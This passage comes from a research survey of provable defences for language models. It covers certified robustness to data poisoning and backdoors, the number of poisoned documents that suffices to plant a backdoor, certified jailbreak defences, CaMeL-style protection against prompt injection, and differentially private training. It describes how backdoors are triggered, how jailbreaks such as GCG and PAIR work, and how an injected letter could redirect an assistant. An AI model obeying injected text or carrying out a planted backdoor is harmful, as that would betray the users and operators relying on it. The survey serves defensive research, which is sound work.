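|---|---|---|
| Stability, plain vote | about 6 tokens | less than 1 |
| Stability, with a run-off | about 8 tokens | about 1 |
| Validity, against one given unsafe answer | 20 to 25 tokens | 8 to 9 |

The stability guarantee covers only eight tokens, which is just the beginning of a sentence, and allows for only one changed example. The validity figures are more useful, because a model that cannot start an unsafe answer may go on to refuse. A third kind of certificate covers a batch of 100 prompts and assumes that the attacker uses the same poisoned examples against all of them. With nine changed examples, it guaranteed that the first token would not begin the unsafe answer in 93% to 99% of cases, compared with 26% to 55% when each prompt was certified separately. This guarantee applies to the share of the batch that is safe, not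 to any particular answer.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested the 20-model vote against an existing backdoor attack, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. The attack is meant to make a model mention a chosen topic, such as Tesla, whenever the trigger is present. In the three cases where the attack worked best against a single model, the vote reduced its success rate from 40.5% to 2.9%, from 47.0% to 1.9%, and from 48.9% to 5.7%.

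This drop was measured, but the proof guarantees nothing here because, with a tenth of the data poisoned, every part almost certainly contained poisoned examples. The attack was also not designed to defeat the vote. Each of the 20 models saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned examples and trained for a twentieth as many steps as the single model, which may explain much of the improvement.

All these certificates cover only the fine-tuning data and assume that the shared base model is clean. In the insurance example, the software company could certify its assistant against someone who slips false letters into the company's collection. But if the laboratory's model already has a backdoor, all 500 fine-tuned copies may inherit it and vote the same way.

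### How few documents an attacker needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that, for at least some backdoors, the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer, because an attacker who needed 0.1% of the data would have to plant more text as models grew.

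They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained each combination three times. The backdoor made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

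The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even as the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

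An attacker will usually want a model to do something more complicated than produce gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pre-training backdoors survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pre-training data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent take a harmful action, survived. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned and one type of trigger, the backdoor worked at least once in 32 tries on 13% of prompts for the smallest model and 93% for the largest.

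However, 0.1% amounted to about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents and a different trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model took the harmful action on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 therefore doesn't apply to every backdoor. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of text for every model, so their results don't show whether the number of documents needed for a harmful action stays constant as the training data grows.

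Damage to a model's general quality follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse poisoned models predict clean text. The relative increase in their error measure was approximately

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Someone who wants to make a model worse at everything needs a noticeable share of the data, so a few hundred documents are mainly a threat as a hidden backdoor.

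### What a certificate for pre-training would cost

To certify by voting that 250 planted documents cannot change an answer, a developer needs that answer to lead by 2 × 250 + 1 = 501 votes. Even if all the models agree, that takes 501 separately pre-trained models. If the leading token usually gets 60% of the votes and the runner-up 20%, it takes 1,253. Covering each additional document requires at least two more models, whereas an attacker can add a document by publishing another web page.

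The developer could divide the existing data among the models. Splitting 260 billion tokens 501 ways leaves about 0.52 billion for each, enough for a model with 26 million weights at 20 tokens per weight. That is about a tenth the size of the smallest model tested with Microsoft's backdoor scanner. Together the 501 models would have about as many weights as one 13-billion-weight model, so running them would be practical. But each would be far too weak to be a useful assistant, and voting can't supply knowledge that none of them has.

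Alternatively, the developer could give each of the 501 models 13 billion weights and its own 260 billion tokens. This would require 130 trillion tokens and 501 times the computing power. No company is likely to do this to protect against a number of poisoned documents that an attacker can easily exceed.

Fine-tuning avoids most of these problems because the models share a base model already trained on the language. In the tool-calling experiment, 100 examples were enough for each model to learn something useful, and Ghitu and Wicker report that training and deploying all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The remaining obstacles are slow answers and the need for a base model the company can trust.

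### Bounding the training process

A developer can train one model, rather than many, and calculate every model that poisoning could have produced. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presented the first framework for doing this without altering the model or the learning algorithm. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extended it to cover privacy and the removal of training data.

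The program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every weight. At each training step, it works out the smallest and largest average gradient g (the direction and size of the correction to the weights) that the attacker could cause by changing up to n examples. It then moves both limits:

θ_low ← θ_low − α g_high

θ_high ← θ_high − α g_low

Here θ is the weight and α is the size of the training step. At the end, the program checks whether every combination of weights within the limits gives the same answer. If so, no permitted poisoning could have changed that answer.

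This usually less than doubles the training time. On handwritten digits, it produced certificates against changed labels in a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a vote among 3,000 models. However, the vote gave stronger guarantees in every test. The limits are looser than necessary because the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, even if no single attack could cause them all. This looseness grows with each training step, so useful guarantees often require short training runs or large batches of data.

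The largest applications so far are to small image networks, which are far smaller than language models. In one, the researchers pre-trained a network to recognise eye disease in retinal scans, then fine-tuned only its last layer, allowing for poisoning in the scans of a condition it had not seen before. The certified accuracy stayed above that of the network without fine-tuning until about 600 of the 3,000 new scans in each batch had wrong labels. They also certified the fine-tuning of a network that predicts a car's steering angle.

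Exact limits can be computed, but this takes far longer. For a model with ten weights, 128 training points and one changed label, the fast method took about two seconds. The exact method took 54 minutes but gave limits about 22 times narrower. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also takes the exact approach, which finds the strongest possible attack along with the guarantee.

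Some guarantees cover only part of what a user needs. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proves limits on how much reversing up to K of the human preferences used to train a language model can distort the gradient. It does not prove that any particular answer stays the same. Differential privacy also limits the influence of a few training records, but the guarantee weakens quickly as their number grows.

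Sosnin and colleagues suggest combining their method with voting, which could greatly reduce the number of models needed. The voting proof assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker full control of a model, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 poisoned documents were not enough. If a developer could prove that controlling any one model takes at least 100 documents, 250 documents could control at most two models, and the proof would need a lead of only five votes instead of 501. Nobody can yet prove anything like this for a language model.

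## What can be proved about hostile inputs?

For image classifiers, researchers can prove that no change to an image below a stated size will alter a particular answer. Comparable proofs for language models cover only a limited number of added or changed words, and an attacker can get around them by rewording the request. Other researchers prove properties of the program around the model. Their guarantees against prompt injection are much stronger, but they don't protect against jailbreaks.

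### Adding noise to images

The best-known method, randomised smoothing, works with any image classifier. The user makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved exactly how much an attacker can alter the picture without changing that answer.

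Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the classifier gives the winning answer on a share p_A of the noisy copies and the runner-up on a share p_B. No change δ to the picture can alter the result of the vote if ‖δ‖ is less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ at 0.5, R is 0.64 if the classifier answers "stop sign" on 90% of the copies and "speed limit" on the other 10%, and 1.16 if it answers "stop sign" on 99%.

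The proof works because changing the picture by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The old and new clouds overlap, so a small move can affect only some of the votes. The classifier that loses the most votes is one that divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. With two possible answers, its share of correct votes falls from p_A to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of 0.64 reduces the share from 90% to 50%. Every other classifier with the same p_A keeps at least as large a share, so the vote is safe against any smaller change. The proof uses no other information about the classifier, so it works for large networks that are too complicated to analyse directly.

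Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, which took 110 seconds per picture. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Classifying a picture without a certificate needs only 100 copies and takes 0.15 seconds.

They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to turn one black pixel white or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The vote was provably correct on 49% of the pictures for all changes up to a distance of 0.5, and on 12% for all changes up to 3.0. Guarantees for larger distances require more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

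These distances are small compared with the standard limit of 8 per pixel. Changing every colour value in a 224 by 224 pixel picture by that much moves the picture a distance of about 12, four times the largest distance tested.

### Erasing words and checking again

Words can't change gradually like pixels, so noise for text has to delete, hide or replace whole characters or tokens, which quickly makes a sentence unreadable. For the same reason, the size of an attack is the number of characters or tokens that the attacker changes.

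Defenders of language models only need to protect against one kind of mistake, because attackers want harmful requests to look harmless and hardly anyone wants the reverse. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses this to build a certificate called erase-and-check. Before the prompt reaches the model, a safety filter checks the full prompt and shortened versions of it. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses the request.

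Suppose an attacker takes a harmful request P and adds a string α of up to d tokens at the end. The system erases one token from the end, then two, and so on up to d. One of the shortened versions must be P itself, so if the filter recognises P, the system will refuse P + α. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this gives

share of P + α refused ≥ share of P flagged by the filter, for every α of up to d tokens

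The proof holds however the attacker found α. The guarantee equals the filter's accuracy on plain harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attack. Kumar and colleagues measured 92% on 520 requests with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with a small classifier they had trained for the purpose.

The number of times the filter has to run depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens, up to 20 of which may be the attacker's, it has to run 21 times if those tokens are all at the end, 611 times if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and about 600 billion times if they may be scattered. Even with the small classifier, protecting against six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

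The defence may also refuse harmless questions from ordinary users. In the test of added endings, the system accepted 97% to 98% of harmless prompts, but ChatGPT had written those prompts, and they covered topics such as supply and demand or Marie Curie. Some harmless questions become alarming when shortened. A programmer who asks "How do I kill a child process in Linux?" may get a refusal because one of the shortened versions is "How do I kill a child".

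### Certificates for fragile attacks

In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) applied the majority vote, already used to defend against attacks on images, to jailbreaks. They had noticed that GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of apparent gibberish to a request, could be disrupted by small changes to the string. Changing 10% of its characters could reduce the attack's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM makes N copies of each prompt, randomly changes q% of the characters in each, and has the model answer every copy. It then returns one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and one of the harmless answers otherwise.

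The proof assumes that an attack is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails if at least k characters of the added string change, and works if fewer do. From k, q and the lengths of the prompt and the string, one can calculate the probability α that a single altered copy gets a harmless answer. The probability that SmoothLLM blocks the attack is then

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

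This is the chance that at least half of N independent copies get a harmless answer. If α is 0.8 and N is 10, the vote blocks the attack 99.4% of the time. But if α is 0.3, it does so only 15% of the time, so voting does worse than a single copy when α is low.

Unlike the earlier certificates, this one depends on a property of the attack, which the attacker chooses. Nothing in the proof prevents an attacker from finding a string that survives many changes. The defender also can't check the assumption for an incoming prompt, because they don't know which characters the attacker added.

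In experiments with more than six copies, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to below 1% on the model Vicuna, and from about 51% to below 1% on Llama 2. An attack adapted to SmoothLLM did no better. SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate only halved on Vicuna and GPT-4. The model must also generate N answers instead of one, and in one setting with 20 copies the defence lowered Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning from 76.7% to 70.3%.

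In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, showed that the assumption rarely holds even for GCG. The attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change, approximately as

success rate ≈ a e^(−bi) + c

where i is the number of changed characters and a, b and c depend on the model, the attack and the type of noise. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. The new certificate uses the same voting formula, with

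α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the changed characters fall in the added string)

In their worked example, GCG's success rate on Llama 2 falls below 5% at six changed characters, so they set k = 6 and ε = 0.05. The prompt has 240 characters, of which the attacker added 100, and the defence changes 24. They conclude that ten copies are enough to block at least 95% of attacks. Their formula gives an even more optimistic result, with α at about 0.93 or higher and ten copies blocking more than 99.9% of attacks.

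That figure depends on the accuracy of the estimate of ε, which comes from attacks already tried. It also assumes that every attack prompt has at most a 5% chance of surviving the noise, but the measured rate is an average over many prompts. If one prompt in 20 survives almost any change and the other 19 never survive, the average is still about 5%, but that one prompt will get past the vote nearly every time.

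The constant c is the success rate that remains however many characters change, so no choice of k can bring ε below it. For PAIR, c is higher and the success rate falls more slowly, because changing a few letters seldom changes what a sentence means. Kumarappan and Mehrotra accept that users would have to measure the decline again for each model and attack.

### Hiding words at random

A certificate based on random deletion doesn't depend on the attack being fragile. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (February 2026) proposed one in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. Their defence hides a random selection of the user's tokens from the model, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote on whether to refuse. They also fine-tuned the model to recognise harmful requests with words missing.

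If the user's text has n tokens and the model sees k of them, the probability that it sees none of r tokens changed by an attacker is

ρ = C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

In these cases the attack has no effect at all. In the worst case, the attacker wins every other vote. The winner loses at most a share 1 − ρ of the votes and the runner-up gains at most as much, so the result is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2(1 − ρ)

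The paper's proof derives this condition, but the theorem and the algorithm use a weaker one, p_A − p_B > 1 − 2ρ. The lead p_A − p_B can't be more than 1, so the correct condition requires ρ to be above one half. When the attacker changes a single token, ρ is the share of tokens hidden from the model, so a system that shows the model half of the tokens or more can't certify even one change.

The table compares the reported certificates with the largest the correct condition could allow. The last column is the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

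| Share of tokens the model sees | Reported median certificate | Most the proof allows | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 tokens | 6 tokens | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 40% | 18 | 1 | 62.4% |
| 50% | 15 | none | 65.8% |
| 70% | 8 | none | 67.9% |
| 90% | 1 | none | 68.3% |

Cheng and colleagues recommend showing the model 70% of the prompt's tokens, because they report that this certifies robustness to eight changed tokens with almost no loss on MMLU. Their own proof, however, gives no guarantee at that setting. The method can still certify a few changed tokens, but only if the model sees so little of the prompt that it becomes much less useful. Each certificate also requires 100,000 runs of the model.

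The error doesn't affect the measured attack results. At the recommended setting, GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, so the defence may be good even though the reported certificates are unsupported.

### Disrupting and repairing the prompt

SmoothLLM makes models less helpful, partly because scrambled prompts confuse them. Lin, Niu and colleagues tried to fix this in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (May 2026) by repairing each copy of the prompt after disrupting it. The repair step might correct the copy's spelling, or paraphrase, summarise or translate it. The model then answers all the repaired copies, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. If the vote is to answer, the model responds to the original prompt.

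They prove that a vote over N copies blocks an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if a single copy leads to a refusal with probability

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

With ten copies and a target of 95%, α has to be at least 0.89, so the guarantee applies only to attacks that a single disrupted and repaired copy would already stop nearly nine times out of ten. The guarantee is also looser than necessary, since the exact voting formula for SmoothLLM reaches 95% with an α of 0.70. For the faster version with two copies, the required α is above 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

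With ten copies, an answer took 7.7 seconds instead of 0.7. Lin and colleagues also compared their method with earlier ones, and the table gives their results for Vicuna. It shows the success rates of three attacks: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which combines jailbreak strategies written in ordinary language. The last column is the share of harmless test prompts whose instructions the model followed.

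| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 96% | 80% | 37.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 19.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 19.8% |
| Disrupt and rectify | 0% | 20% | 38% | 36.7% |

The new method keeps most of the model's usefulness, while erase-and-check and SmoothLLM roughly halve it. The comparison may be a little unfair to SmoothLLM, because Robey and colleagues also described a version that answers the original prompt after a successful vote, and they found no loss on the same kind of test. When PAIR could adapt to the defence, its success rate against disrupt-and-rectify rose only from 20% to 22%. But AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded against it 38% of the time. This doesn't contradict the defence's guarantee, because the theorem doesn't cover attacks that a single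 copy rarely stops.

### Does rewording defeat these proofs?

An attacker can reword a harmful request completely or split it into harmless-looking questions. Erase-and-check guarantees a refusal only if the filter flags the request as harmful once the added tokens are removed. A reworded request is a new P, which may be unlike anything in the filter's training data. Increasing d doesn't help, because the attacker hasn't added any tokens to remove.

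A bounded guarantee still removes a whole class of attacks. A program can generate endless strings like GCG's, and one string may work on many requests and several models. If none of these strings works, attackers have to find a convincing new wording.

This reply is reasonable, but the table suggests that this class of attacks is easy to deal with in other ways. A perplexity filter, which rejects text that looks like gibberish, stopped GCG completely with almost no loss of usefulness. The filter has no certificate, though, and attackers have since learned to write added strings that read like normal text. Erase-and-check also covers those strings, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as they're short enough, but it needs extra filter runs and wrongly refuses some questions. SmoothLLM and its two successors offer less, because their guarantees depend on how the attack behaves.

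### Proving things about the program instead

Guarantees are easier to prove against prompt injection than against jailbreaking, because a developer can often say exactly what must not happen. In the insurance example, the assistant must not send a customer's file to a stranger. Ordinary program code can enforce this rule even if the model follows every injected instruction.

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025) does this by dividing the work between two models. The programmer Simon Willison proposed such a division in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

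The first model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. The second model reads untrusted material, such as letters and web pages, but has no tools. It can only return a value that the plan specifies, such as a name or a summary. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.

Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the day's post, and one letter contains an instruction to forward other customers' files. The first model plans three steps: read the letters, have the second model summarise them, and show the result. The instruction may fool the second model, but the plan has no step for sending files, and nothing in the letter can add one.

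This isn't enough if the plan already includes sending something. The employee might ask the assistant to send a claim form to the address given in a letter, and an attacker could trick the second model into returning a different address. CaMeL therefore labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the developer's security policy. A rule in that policy could forbid sending a customer's file to any address that came from a letter, regardless of what the second model outputs.

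So untrusted text can't instruct the planning model, and values taken from it can reach a tool only where the policy allows. Unlike the certificates earlier in this section, this guarantee covers every possible wording of the injection. It depends on the user's request being trustworthy, the labels and policy being right, and the interpreter working correctly.

The guarantee also leaves out several kinds of harm. A malicious letter can still make the summary false, and the employee may act on that summary. CaMeL doesn't prevent jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user, whom the system treats as trusted. If a policy allows a harmful action, CaMeL will allow it.

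### Gaps in the tracking, and lost tasks

Tracking every movement of data through a program is difficult. An assistant might read a confidential medical field and then send either "approved" or "refused" to an outside address. Neither word is confidential, but the recipient learns something about the field from which word arrives. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, deliberately doesn't track secrets through such choices. It also gives two examples of gaps in CaMeL's tracking, and concludes that neither system has a sound guarantee for the arbitrary programs that agents write and run. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that Python makes strong guarantees harder, partly because a program's errors can change which steps it runs.

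These systems also complete fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, the simulated workplace for testing prompt injection, CaMeL and FIDES reduced task completion by up to 30%. Some of this loss is inherent in the design. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email asks, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the email, which the system is designed to prevent. Other tasks fail because a policy blocks a harmless action, although a developer can let a person approve such actions.

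In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues openly accept this loss, saying in a passage that Willison quotes that their designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. This may matter very little to an insurer that needs the same ten tasks every day, but it matters much more for a general assistant. The loss also has to be compared with that of defences without a guarantee, such as the detector PIGuard, which also made Gemini 2.5 Pro much less useful.

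### Checking the whole plan

CaMeL checks each tool call when it happens, so it may detect a forbidden step only after most of the task is done. It also has no natural way to express a rule about the whole task, such as "if you open an incident ticket, you must eventually close it". In September 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues added a check that runs before any tool is called.

Their system turns the plan into a diagram of all the states that it could pass through. A program called a model checker then searches the diagram for a path that breaks a rule. A rule about payments might be

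Always(send money → neither the recipient nor the amount came from an untrusted source)

If the checker finds a violation, it returns the offending path, which the planning model can use to repair the plan. The diagram allows loops to repeat any number of times, so the checker may reject some safe plans, but this simplification doesn't hide violations. CaMeL's own checks still run afterwards, because some facts, such as who may read a particular file, are known only when the plan runs.

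A language model can also translate rules from ordinary English into this formal notation. But the proof covers only the formal rule, so if the translation is wrong, the checker may approve a plan that breaks the rule the developer intended.

Agents that keep notes between requests can carry an attack from one request to a later one. The insurer's assistant might save a summary of a malicious letter and read it days later while working for a different employee. If the summary has lost its label, the system will treat the attacker's text as trusted. *SPA* (August 2026) extends the method to such agents by keeping the labels attached to stored material and never showing its contents to the planning model. It also introduces AgentDojo-MQ, a version of AgentDojo in which an attack planted during one request can take effect in a later one.

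## What can be proved about privacy?

Differential privacy lets a developer prove that no single piece of training text has much influence on a finished model. The largest language model with such a guarantee for its pre-training text has only a billion weights, and researchers disagree about whom the guarantee protects. For other models, evidence about privacy comes from attacking them, and many published tests of those attacks were invalid.

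### What epsilon and delta promise

Differential privacy compares two runs of the same training program A. One run uses a dataset D, and the other uses D′, which differs from D by a single record. The program satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set O of possible trained models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] + δ

The probabilities come from random noise that the program adds during training. A small ε means that the two runs have nearly the same probability of producing any given set of models, so the finished model reveals little about whether the record was in the training data. δ is a small allowance for cases in which this limit fails.

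Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain letter was in the training data. If we ignore δ, studying the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε. The table shows how confident the observer can become.

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

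With ε at 8, the proof hardly limits what the observer can learn about whether the letter was there, but it limits guesses about the letter's contents much better. If the letter contains a random ten-digit number, someone who has never seen the model has a one in ten billion chance of guessing it. With a negligible δ, studying the model raises that chance to at most about one in three million. A weak guarantee can therefore still prevent a model from leaking secrets that are hard to guess. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, note that an ε of 1,000 gives no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, but cite earlier work in which even larger values stopped attackers from reconstructing training data.

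### Training with noise

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary training. At each step, the program picks a random batch of about B examples. For each example separately, it calculates the gradient g, the correction that this example alone would make to the weights. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shortens it to that length:

clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

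The program then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σC/B to the correction for each weight. Because of the clipping, one example can move the average by at most C/B, and the noise hides changes of about that size.

Each step still leaks a little, so developers add up the loss over the whole training run, a calculation called privacy accounting. The total depends on σ, the number of steps and the chance that any given example is in a batch. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) explains that developers often track the total in a related measure that is easier to add up, then convert it to ε and δ at the end. After training, nobody can weaken the guarantee by studying the weights or asking the model more questions.

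The same paper objects that DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, although many companies let customers see only the outputs. It proposes adding noise when the model generates text, scaled to how much the models in an ensemble disagree. This could work for a company that keeps its weights private, but not for an open-weight model, whose users can leave the noise out.

### Why private models are small

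Calculating a separate gradient for every example takes extra memory and time, but the noise is the bigger problem. McKenna and colleagues measured its effect by training models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in missing words, at 18 noise levels and without noise. How well the models performed depended mainly on model size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

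Larger batches reduce the noise in the averaged gradient. Google's VaultGemma, which has about a billion weights, used a σ of 0.61 and batches of about 518,000 text sequences. The noise added across all the weights at each step had a total length of about 0.04 times the clipping limit. With the same σ and a batch of 1,000, it would have been about 19 times the limit. The average of the clipped gradients can never be longer than the limit, so the noise would have hidden the useful correction.

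A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can use these large batches only by training a smaller model. McKenna and colleagues found that, with 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one. For ε between 1 and 10, a private model typically needs 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per weight instead of the usual 20.

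Extra computing power also eventually stops helping. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, the improvement levelled off at about 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. Further improvement requires more people's data or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-weight model well could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

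### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as an open-weight model trained privately from the start. Its guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), the training data was the 13 trillion tokens Google had used for Gemma 2 27B, mostly English web pages, code and scientific articles.

The reported settings imply that the model processed about 53 trillion tokens in training, in about four passes through the data. That is 53,000 tokens per weight, and it took about as much computing as training an ordinary model with 50 billion weights on 20 tokens per weight. Google's team had refitted the scaling laws for private models and predicted this model's final error to within 1%. The laws therefore seem reliable at this size, though nobody has tested them on a much larger private model.

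The VaultGemma team tested for memorisation by prompting each model with the first 50 tokens from each of about a million random samples of training text and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They also counted near-copies, with up to 10% of the text changed. They found no memorised text in VaultGemma and some in every ordinary Gemma model. With no cases in a million samples, VaultGemma's true rate of memorisation is probably below three in a million, but this estimate applies only to this way of prompting, while the privacy proof covers others too.

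VaultGemma performs much worse than ordinary models of its size. The first three rows of the table come from the technical report. The last two come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which asked the models to write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of their claims that the real articles supported.

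| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Supported claims, science articles | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |
| Supported claims, articles about AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |

Google describes the gap as roughly five years, but GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it was closer to six. The most worrying result is that VaultGemma and GPT-2 scored about the same on the science articles. These were written after 2020, so they were probably in VaultGemma's training data and can't have been in GPT-2's. Another language model judged the claims, and it sometimes agreed poorly with human judges, so small differences in these scores mean little, though the eleven-point gap to Gemma 3 is harder to dismiss.

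No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been pre-trained privately from the start as of December 2026. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pre-trained model.

### Does protecting a sequence protect a person?

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a single sequence, roughly 800 words of English. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model has essentially not learned it. If many sequences contain the fact, the model can generally provide it.

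The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. For a record that appears k times, the general rule multiplies ε by k, so two copies raise VaultGemma's limit from 2 to 4. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the text was in the training data can then become 98% sure, instead of 88%. A 3,000-word letter fills about four sequences, so its ε can also rise, to as much as 8. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. Because the guarantee counts each copy as a separate unit, seven copies would give an ε of 14, which allows near certainty. These are upper limits, and an actual attack may reveal much less.

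User-level privacy protects all of a user's text together. Sinha and McKenna say this would be better where the developer knows which text belongs to whom. It is hard to do for web pages, which often have no clear owner.

Even user-level privacy protects only what people write themselves. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob about her divorce. Bob then mentions it to Charlie and asks Alice about custody of the children. Removing everything Alice wrote would leave Bob's messages about the divorce in the data. In a real case from Enron's published emails, an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. Protecting the wife's own messages would not have hidden it.

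Differential privacy hides rare information and lets a model learn common information, on the assumption that common information is less private. The same paper argues that this assumption often fails. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, leaked documents about offshore companies, for over a year before publishing anything. A model trained on their emails would have seen the secret many times, in different words, so deleting duplicate messages would not have removed it. Companies also share confidential information with thousands of employees, so no number of repetitions reliably separates secrets from public knowledge.

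Despite this objection, VaultGemma's guarantee is still useful, because it covers realistic privacy problems such as a stranger's phone number in a single old document. But a developer who calls the whole model "private" promises more than has been proved. McKenna and colleagues also say that developers must choose the protected unit carefully, and that differential privacy alone may not be enough for training on user data.

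### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Most developers who use differential privacy apply it only to fine-tuning. They start with an ordinary model trained on public data and add noise while training it further on sensitive data. This works far better than private training from scratch. On ImageNet, a classifier trained privately from scratch reached about 39% accuracy with ε at 8. One pre-trained on four billion web images and then fine-tuned privately reached 86.8% with ε at 1, about as accurate as the best classifier trained on ImageNet without differential privacy.

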